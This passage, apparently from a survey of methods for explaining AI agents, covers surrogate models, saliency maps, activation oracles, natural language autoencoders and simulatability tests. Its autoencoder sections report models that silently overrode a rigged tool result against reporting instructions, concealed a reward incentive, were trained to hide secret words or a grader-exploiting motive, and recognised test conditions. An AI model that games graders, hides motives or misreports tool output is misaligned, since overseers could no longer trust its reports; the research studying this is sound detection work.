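SySLLM also summarised a seventh agent, which acted at random. The expert comparison didn't include this summary, but it is a good control because the agent had no strategy to find, and an explainer that always expected a purpose would have invented one. Reassuringly, SySLLM described the behaviour as unstructured and mentioned that the agent picked up keys and dropped them again without using them.

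The agreement with the experts is strong evidence that the summaries describe the agents' visible behaviour well. It is weaker evidence about the agents' reasons, because the experts also saw only the behaviour and could have made the same guesses as the language model. For instance, SySLLM described one agent as turning towards the nearest key or door, and called this a simple rule of minimising distance. Anyone can see the turning in a video, but the network may not compute a distance.

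All three experts rejected the statement that another agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Admoni and colleagues suggest it may have been made up. The statement also concerns what the agent attends to, which nobody can confirm or refute by watching it move.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, compare the text with the agent's actions more directly. Their program groups similar states and, for each action, fills in a template such as "speed is low AND distance is high". They used a template because the three language models they had tried for this step left out some of the information. The program then turns the explanation back into rules. If the same condition appears under two actions, the rules can favour the action the agent took more often. The researchers can then count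 how often the rules choose the agent's recorded action, and can also let the rules control the task in the agent's place.

### What a matching action proves

An explanation that is a set of rules imitating the agent is a surrogate model, like Zhang and colleagues' decision tree. In his survey, Saulières counts 34 works that explain a policy by training a surrogate for it, and half of them use decision trees. *ATLAS* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that break into vulnerable computers. It turns records of their actions into a diagram of stages and the transitions between them.

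The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. The main objection to surrogates is that they can give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose a simulated car is trained on a course where every obstacle happens to be red. The car's network brakes when the distance to an obstacle gets small. A decision tree trained to imitate it might instead test for a red patch of a certain size, and would brake at the same moments. A language model given the tree's path would explain that the car brakes because it detects red. Nobody could find this mistake from recordings of the course, but a test with a grey obstacle would reveal it, because the network would brake and the tree would not.

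*ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, gives a real example. It compares a small decision tree trained to predict people's incomes with a second tree that approximates a more complex model. Both trees correctly put the same person in the high-income class, but they used rules involving different features.

That surrogate had a fidelity of 92.1%. A chess surrogate with the same fidelity would differ from its engine on about three moves in a 40-move game, and those could easily be the moves the player most wants explained. A deeper tree could have raised the fidelity, but its rules would have been harder to read.

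In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained simple surrogates to imitate neural networks that predict numbers. Some closely matched the network's outputs but lost the improvement in accuracy that distinguished the network from simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real data less well than a straight-line formula fitted directly to it. By analogy, a surrogate for a strong engine could reproduce its ordinary moves but miss what makes the engine strong.

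Some researchers have tried to measure more than whether the surrogate's outputs match the original's. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) mentions work on "internal fidelity", which compares how much each input feature contributes to the output in the surrogate and in the original. In the car example, this could show that colour affects the tree's output but not the network's. It would not show how the network combines the features it does use.

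Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, and that how much is enough depends on its purpose and audience. They point out that people explain the behaviour of other people and of pets with rough mental models, and use those models to plan successfully.

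"Faithful enough" is a reasonable standard for many purposes. Someone working beside a rescue robot mainly needs to know whether it will explore the next room or stop at the rubble. But the standard doesn't specify how faithful the explanation is or in which situations, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure both.

### From saliency maps to experiments on the agent

Before language models became common explainers, researchers who studied game-playing agents faced a similar problem with pictures. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. One way to make it is to blur a small area of the screen, measure how much the network's scores for the possible actions change, and repeat this for every area. This requires more access than watching the agent play, and people still have to interpret the highlighted areas themselves.

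In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good tactic is to clear a tunnel through the bricks at one side so that the ball can reach the top rows. Saliency maps sometimes highlight the area around the tunnel, which may suggest, but doesn't prove, that the agent has learned to aim for it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about such agents. Forty of the claims suggested what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers therefore tested three claims of this kind themselves, by changing the state of the game and observing what happened:

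- In Breakout, they moved the wall of bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient. Instead, its saliency decreased when they moved it left and increased when they moved it right.
- In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. The saliency hardly changed, but the agent played worse, by different amounts depending on the change.
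- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Measurements found no substantial relationship between saliency and distance, even when the researchers moved the enemies.

In the second test, the map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how. The Breakout test refutes the general claim that people had read into the picture, but it doesn't prove that the agent ignores tunnels, since the agent may have learned to aim only for those on one side. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for coming up with hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by experiment.

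*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) then tested the maps themselves more systematically. Its computational comparison of several methods included a check on whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. Some earlier maps for image classifiers had failed this kind of check because they looked much the same whatever the network's parameters were.

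More recent explainers use altered situations as part of the explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learns to predict how its surroundings will change after each action. A second model learns to work backwards from a result to the situation that would have come before it. If a user wanted the agent to take a different action, the system generates a picture of surroundings in which the agent would have taken it. Somebody can then test the explanation by recreating the pictured situation and seeing what the agent does. Mark Riedl also worked on the Frogger rationales, where a sentence about jumping to the next log is hard to test.

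Language models can also run such comparisons on request. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a set of existing explanation tools. The language model chooses the appropriate tool for a user's question, and the tool might calculate the most important variables, the expected outcome, or what would have happened under a different policy. The language model then puts the result into words, so its explanation is based on a calculation and not only on its own expectations.

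*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an explainer can find out by designing its own experiments, without seeing inside the agent. Twelve current language models tried to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs, drawn from five games including poker. In each of five rounds, a model watched the hidden program play against 20 opponents. It could also write up to five opponents of its own to force the program into situations that would reveal its strategy. It then had to submit a program that would make the same choices.

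The researchers measured the average difference D between the two programs' actions in games that the model had not seen. The score is the share of the initial difference D₀ that the model eliminated:

Δ = 1 − D_min / D₀

where D₀ belongs to a simple starting program and D_min is the model's best result. If the average difference falls from 0.50 to 0.15, for example, the score is 70%. GPT-5 scored 71.9% and the weakest model 33.8%. In one case, GPT-5 worked out that a snake-like character seemed to avoid unsafe moves, head for the nearest food, and prefer vertical moves when two were equally good. Because it had to write this as code, every part of the explanation was open to testing.

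Being able to experiment helped less than one might expect. It reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average difference from 0.26 to 0.20 but GPT-5's only from 0.16 to 0.15, and two weaker models barely improved on average. An experiment is useful only if it distinguishes between the remaining possibilities, and GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

Replacing the raw records with a summary in words usually made the reconstruction worse. This matters because a human listener would normally receive only the summary. The average difference rose from 0.23 to 0.35 for GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 0.15 to 0.17 for GPT-5. In the game Halite, the summaries often worked better than the records.

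Even imperfect reconstructions were useful. Language models given the reconstructed code wrote programs that beat the hidden one more often than did programs written by models given only the rules. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that a rough account can be good enough. But Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that different programs can behave almost identically in a limited number of games.

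## Explainers that read the agent's internal states

Programs that behave alike can differ inside, as the three Nim players do, so an explainer that reads an agent's internal states may be able to answer questions that behaviour leaves open. If a knight fork decided the club player's rook move, the engine's activations should contain some information about the fork, but the explainer still has to put it into words.

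Most researchers who work on this problem study language models, not chess engines. They want to know what a model represents but doesn't write, such as a secret or a suspicion that someone is testing it. Language models are also more practical to study, because researchers can train a copy of the model to describe the original's activations in English.

### Naming what a neuron responds to

The smallest part of a network that researchers have tried to describe is the *neuron*, a unit that outputs one number for each *token* (a word or part of a word) the network reads. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. The method has three steps:

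1. GPT-4 sees some passages along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short label for what the neuron responds to, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe.
2. GPT-4 then reads passages without the real activations and predicts them from the label.
3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The model in the second step stands in for a listener, and the score measures how well that model can predict the neuron's activity from the label. OpenAI's summary of the work reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. More capable explainers scored higher on average, and GPT-4's scores improved when it revised its labels after thinking of possible counterexamples.

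Even a high score is weak evidence of what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that high-scoring labels were often wrong even about what a neuron responds to. They tested 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences that should activate each neuron if its label was right and text that did activate it. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the examples that fitted its label, and only 50% of the examples it responded to fitted the label. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a Wednesday but not to a Thursday.

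Such labels could still score well because the scoring used only ten passages, five in which the neuron was most active and five random ones. Suppose a label reads "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. The mistake can show up only if at least one of the random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

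Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the labelled neurons as the labels suggest. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. In most of the tasks they tried, swapping the values of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels worked no better than swapping those of random neurons, though labels about numbers were an exception.

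When the researchers stopped choosing neurons by label and chose ones whose activity closely followed the relevant words, the swaps worked much better, but each swap still needed hundreds of neurons. Changing a single neuron did not have the expected effect on the output in any task. A concept like "year" seems to be spread over many neurons, so even a perfect label for one of them would explain very little of the model's behaviour.

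### Asking questions about an activation

Later methods describe whole activations instead of single neurons. An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations together with a written question about them. For example, if the agent has just read a film review, the question might be whether the review is positive, and the oracle has to answer without seeing the review. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the name, building on earlier work that trained models to answer narrower sets of questions.

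The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the program adds the agent's activation **v** to the oracle's own activation **h** at that placeholder:

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

Dividing **v** by its length ‖**v**‖ keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖**h**‖ gives it the same length as the oracle's activation. This prevents very large activations from overwhelming the rest of the prompt.

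Training the oracle requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the agent had received, yes-or-no questions about a text it had read, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. The answers all concern text around the activations, not how the agent used an activation to choose its output. The oracle therefore learns to read content, but it may not learn to read the agent's reasons.

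The oracles nevertheless found information that was nowhere in the text. Some test agents had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internal states. In another test, where agents followed a coded instruction they were not supposed to reveal, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of three such tests, however, the oracle did worse than having the agent continue a sentence such as "The secret is", which requires no access to internal states.

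Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tried the published oracles on new problems and had much less success. The answers were often too vague to be disproved, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, reported that about half of the free-text answers were too general to check.

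Many of the apparent successes also had a simpler explanation, which Jakkli and colleagues call *text inversion*. Because an oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby tokens, it can reconstruct the text the agent was reading and base its answer on that. A chess explainer could similarly recover the position from Leela's activations and comment on it as any strong player would. Its comments would depend on the activations, so shuffling the activations would ruin the comments, but they wouldn't contain anything about Leela's reasons.

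Better training data has modestly improved oracles' answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), trained oracles on text that the agent had produced, using tasks designed to require more than reconstructing that text. The oracles then made up less and gave less vague answers.

### Confidence and blind spots

A non-expert who doubts an answer will naturally ask the explainer how sure it is. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether asking works for four oracles, using agents that each hid one of 20 secret words. They compared several ways of measuring confidence, each on 6,000 questions per oracle. The table's last column shows how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover the four oracles.

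| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Correct answer gets higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 40–53% |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| The oracle scores each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote did not reliably show which answers were right. One oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often each answer appears works much better. In one example, an oracle gave both a right and a wrong answer a score of 100%, but it repeated the right one in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in only 10%.

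Scoring a list of candidates works best, which shows that the oracles can extract more than they write. When an oracle named none of the 20 words, it had usually written something like "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, it still scored the correct word highest on the list. A chess explainer could similarly score a list of common reasons for a move. But the list might omit the real reason, and someone investigating an unknown agent often has no list at all.

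Some errors don't show up as low confidence. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained agents to hide the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book", then trained oracles on the agents' activations. For agents that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, oracles trained on an agent with the same word found the hidden word only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on agents with a different word and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. Bersia and Gaintseva had expected each oracle to become a specialist in its own agent.

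A probe could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations, and undoing the changes from training in some of its middle layers made the correct answer more likely. When an agent was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on one of the words tended to miss that word and find the other. The effect was much weaker for agents that had learned to refuse questions about their word. All of the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter model.

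Bersia and Gaintseva didn't establish why this happens. One possible cause is that the hidden word left a trace in nearly all of the oracle's training activations, but no training question was about the word, so training wouldn't have penalized the oracle for ignoring the trace. If so, an explainer trained on a single agent could be worst at reporting that agent's most constant habits. For example, an explainer trained only on Leela might leave out Leela's learned caution.

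### Descriptions that have to recreate the activation

Activation oracles depend on questions whose answers somebody already knows, which seriously limits their use for discovering anything new. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that needs no such questions. The researchers, from Claude's developer Anthropic, judge a description of an activation by whether another model can recreate the activation from it.

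An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder the code is English text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the agent:

- The *verbalizer* receives an activation **h** in the place where a token would normally go, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
- The *reconstructor* consists of the agent's layers up to the one that **h** came from. It reads only the description and outputs a vector AR(z) that should match **h**.

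Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E ‖**h** − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction, because the right answer **h** is known. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller distance. To put the error on a common scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues calculate the *fraction of variance explained*:

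FVE = 1 − L / E ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²

Here **h̄** is the average activation. Suppose guessing **h̄** every time gives an average squared distance of 1.0, and reconstructing from the descriptions gives 0.3. The FVE is then 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions contain much, but not all, of the information about the activations.

The loss does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore gave both parts a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one broke off. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. The warm start alone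 gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned.

The warm start makes the descriptions readable but also affects what they are likely to contain. Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its account of another model's thinking was a guess. The verbalizer learned to describe internal states from thousands of these guesses, which meet the definition used for confabulation, though most were presumably sensible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

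They also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code hidden in normal-looking English, in which case rewording a description should have made the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

A higher FVE doesn't always mean better descriptions. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that the researchers expected to be in the activations. This comparison is loose because the three agents are different models. Within each training run, the descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose, but sometimes only a little. On one of these tests, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score rose from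 83% to 86%.

### From a rabbit to a mouse

The researchers tested some descriptions by changing them and checking whether the agent changed too. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit several times at the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line.

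They edited this description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two vectors. The difference between them, **Δ**, points from the rabbit version to the mouse version, and the researchers added it to the agent's real activation at the line break:

**h** ← **h** + α‖**h**‖ · **Δ** / ‖**Δ**‖

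where α sets the strength of the change. It worked about half the time, for example when Opus 4.6 wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the state the verbalizer described affects how the line ends. The result is weaker evidence that the state is a plan for a rhyme, since "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Adding a vector that stands for mice could simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this problem and partly address it with a second experiment.

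In that experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would be penalised, and added the resulting vector to the activation at a single token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit replaced "reward" with "penalty" and didn't insert an odd number, so the vector can't have worked just by making the inserted words more likely. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the publicly available version of the model.

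### The tool result that the model ignored

Anthropic found another case while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. A user asked the model to use a program to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the program to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the program had returned a different result, despite instructions to report results accurately.

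Someone who saw only the answer might think that Opus 4.6 had misread the output, or that it had noticed the error and silently corrected it. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had calculated 491 before it called the program and then relied on its own result. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

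They checked the first part of this account with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus 4.6 was still reading the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the 92 in the program's output. This supports the claim about where the answer came from, but the graph can't establish whether "deception" was the right word for what happened at the final token.

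In a third case, the researchers used evidence from outside the model to check what the descriptions suggested. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. A description can therefore be a useful lead even if nobody has established exactly what the model was representing.

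### True themes and invented details

Many statements in the descriptions are false. In the rabbit example, the verbalizer quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, including "Wearing my white jacket". To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then extracted the claims that could be checked against each text and judged whether they were true.

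Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were related to the text, which makes them harder to spot.

Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. This test can be used without knowing the answer, but it isn't conclusive, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and could lead the verbalizer to repeat the same mistake. It also requires a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

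The reconstructor provides another, weaker signal of whether a claim is true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though they contributed less and took up space. The descriptions also became less well written over time.

All of these results concern claims about the text the agent was reading, which the researchers could check. They don't show how often the verbalizer is right about what the agent intends, suspects or is about to do. A listener is most likely to care about those claims, which could be more or less reliable than claims about the text.

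The public announcement makes this difference easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and describes the method as one that speaks for itself. On the same page, Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong, that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and that its researchers read the explanations for themes. Someone who wants to know why a model refused their request will probably read a single explanation for its details instead.

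Even so, the descriptions helped with one difficult task. The researchers had a Claude model investigate a model they had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator found this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use an autoencoder and in less than 3% when it could not. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from autoencoders for a later layer included some of the odd behaviours but not the motive. When a description leaves out a motive, that is therefore poor evidence that the agent doesn't have one.

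### Can a description identify a state without explaining it?

Šekrst and Geld object that the whole approach rewards a description for *identifying* a state, by saying when it occurs, rather than for *characterizing* it, by saying what it does. In their example, a verbalizer describes a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can recreate the activation from the first part alone, the claim about softening bad news can be true, false or missing without changing the score.

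When the second part does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on how close the resulting vector is to the original, so it still doesn't test truth. Šekrst and Geld use this to explain why removing a false but related claim did more damage than removing a false and unrelated one. If the reconstructor rewarded truth instead of closeness, they argue, all false claims would count the same.

Training the verbalizer and reconstructor together makes the problem worse. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "estimating the reader's social class" when the agent is softening bad news. The reconstructor will be trained to map that phrase to the right activation, and will do so as well as it would from the correct description. The penalty on changes of style doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the description in English.

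Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal feature for Texas and answered "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". This test could have disproved the explanation, because the model might have kept answering "Austin".

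But the mouse and reward experiments are tests of the same kind. The researchers changed a description and made a prediction about the agent's response that could have been wrong. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited words only pick out a different region of the space of possible activations. The agent's changed behaviour, not the reconstruction score, showed that the state mattered.

This reply is correct about the score, so nobody should conclude from an FVE of 0.7 that a description gives the agent's real reasons. It also shows how useful the method can be, because the reconstructor makes such tests easy to run, a use Šekrst and Geld themselves propose. A researcher would edit the part of a description about what a state does and check whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that part, and readers should see it marked as unverified. If it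 does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the agent's activation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as the description implies.

Even a successful test can fit several descriptions of the model. After the reward experiment, one could say that Opus 4.6 *believed* even numbers would be rewarded, that it represented an instruction it had just read, or that it had a tendency to produce even numbers. Šekrst and Geld point out that all three would respond to the edit in the same way. Other tests could separate some of them. For example, rewriting the instruction should change a representation of it but might not affect a general tendency towards even numbers. The choice of description may not matter much to a listener who only wants to know how the model will respond to a different reward.

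A description's accuracy matters more when it suggests a suspicion or a hidden aim. According to Anthropic, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in 26% of the problems in a well-known programming test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks would follow the same pattern, without the model having anything like the thought "this is a test".

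Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are often weakest for the claims that most need them. Researchers can check a claim about rhymes or Russian answers, but they may have no independent record of a real model's hidden aim. The investigator's success in finding the hidden motive doesn't fully answer this objection, because the researchers knew what to look for in its reports. Still, a suspected aim usually implies something about behaviour. If weakening the supposed state changes the agent's behaviour only where the aim would matter, the description has passed a demanding test, even though nobody can observe the aim itself.

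### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

The verbalizer, the reconstructor and most activation oracles start as copies of the agent, so these methods come close to having a model explain itself. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether this helps by training language models to explain parts of their own computation, including what certain internal features represent and the effect of replacing one activation with another. The models explained their own computations better than a different model did, an advantage known as *privileged access*. Models could also learn to interpret other models' activations.

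A copy of the agent may be better at reading the agent's states because it has the same layers and nearly the same weights, so a given direction in an activation already means roughly the same thing in both. A different model first has to learn what the activations represent, as QUEEN did with Leela's. The copy could therefore have this advantage without anything like introspection or any record of how the agent used its states.

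A copy of the agent may also inherit its tendency to leave out what it has learned to conceal. The evidence on this is encouraging but limited. The autoencoder that helped find the hidden motive started as a copy of the model that had learned to conceal it, and its descriptions still mentioned the motive in some cases. In most attempts, though, the investigator failed to find the motive. An unrelated explainer wouldn't inherit this tendency, but it would probably be worse at reading the activations, and a listener could easily mistake its errors for real findings.

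The club player does not have this choice. Leela's network outputs moves and evaluations, not words, so training a copy of it on summaries would not be enough to make it a verbalizer. Its explainer has to be a different model with a trained connection to Leela, as in QUEEN and LLAMIA. Li and colleagues compared language models, which have all learned from similar text. A chess network and a language model have much less in common, so the disadvantage of using a different model as the explainer could be considerably larger.

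## Testing an explanation by what it lets a listener predict

An explainer may work from an engine's printout, its moves or its activations, but the club player always gets a paragraph of text with no obvious way to check it. One way to test the explanation is to see whether it helps a listener predict what the engine will do. Somebody shows the listener the engine's move and the explanation, sets up a slightly different position, and asks what the engine will play there. If the explanation describes the engine correctly, the listener should predict better with it than without it. *Simulatability* is the difference between how well a listener predicts an agent's behaviour with an explanation and without one.

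*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a compact notation for the two conditions. Call the original position x, the agent's choice there y, the explanation e and the new position x′. The listener P makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The agent then makes its own choice in x′, which shows whether each prediction was right. Over many positions, this gives an accuracy A₁ without the explanation and an accuracy A₂ with it. The difference is the *simulatability gain*:

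gain = A₂ − A₁

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, applied this subtraction to written explanations because a listener can often guess the agent's output from the input alone, and the explanation deserves no credit for that. A listener who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

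normalised gain = (A₂ − A₁) / (1 − A₁)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, the gain is 12 points and the normalised gain is 0.4, which means the explanation removed 40% of the listener's errors. A negative value means the listener would have done better without the explanation.

### Positions where two accounts disagree

The choice of new positions matters as much as the formula. Suppose the club player has two accounts of the engine's rook move and finds 100 similar positions. According to one account, the engine puts a rook on an open file whenever it can. According to the other, the engine is stopping a knight fork. In 90 of the positions, one rook move does both, so the two accounts predict the same move, and the engine plays it. In the other 10, stopping the fork requires a different move, and the engine plays that move every time.

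| Account | All 100 positions | The 90 where the accounts agree | The 10 where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open file | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Knight fork | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The false account is right 90% of the time, but only in positions where the true account predicts the same move, so its successes don't favor it over the true one. Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the problem. If a beginner can predict 30 of the 100 moves without help, the false account still adds 60 points, compared with 70 for the true one. A small test could miss the difference, since a random sample of 20 positions has roughly a one in ten chance of including none of the 10 where the accounts differ. Testers therefore need to look for positions where the explanation and its rivals predict different moves.

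When a listener predicts an agent correctly after reading an explanation, often the most serious doubt is whether the listener would have guessed the same answer anyway. To address this, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, have a language model write variations on a question and keep only those where the agent and the listener disagree about the right answer. A listener that just solves the problem will then mispredict the agent, so it has to rely on the agent's written reasoning.

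Hase and Potts also label individual cases. An explanation is *actively helpful* if the listener is right with it and wrong without it, and *actively harmful* if the reverse is true. These labels are useful because an average can hide the harm. An explainer that helps in 10 cases and harms in none has the same net gain as one that helps in 30 and harms in 20, but most people would rather rely on the first.

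The gain also depends on the listener, so it is not a fixed property of the explanation. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, language models answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. Two other models, acting as listeners, then predicted the answers to altered questions, for example with "car" changed to "sports car". The same explanations raised the weaker listener's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. For one type of question, the stronger listener could predict 63% of the answers without an explanation, so it had less to gain.

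### Playing chess from a description

Chess allows a more demanding test, in which the listener has to play from the explanation. Cui and colleagues, who put parts of Stockfish's strategy into words, treat the description as a code. One language model compresses the strategy into text, and another has to recover the strategy from that text by playing.

A complete strategy would give a move for every position, so the test uses puzzles a few moves long and keeps only three strong replies at each of the opponent's turns. If the player moves three times and the opponent has about 35 legal replies each time, the full strategy has to specify about 1 + 35 + 35² = 1,261 moves for the player. The pruned strategy has to specify 1 + 3 + 3² = 13.

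A language model then receives the position and this tree, and writes a short description for another player. In some versions it works instead from concepts that users of the chess site Lichess have attached to the puzzle, such as "fork" or "king safety". In others, the model criticises its own description and revises it up to three times.

The test of the description goes like this:

1. The player, another language model, reads the description and chooses a move.
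2. Stockfish supplies up to three strong replies.
3. The player answers each of them, and Stockfish evaluates the resulting positions.
4. Play continues from the reply that the player handled worst, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the puzzle ends.

The score is the player's chance of winning from the final position, which Cui and colleagues calculate from Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · cp))

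For example, a one-pawn lead gives 0.59 and a three-pawn lead gives 0.75. The table shows average scores on 100 puzzles for two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. In this table, o3 wrote all the descriptions.

| What the player receives besides the position | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Nothing, but it may reconsider each move | 0.698 | 0.142 |
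| The list of concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
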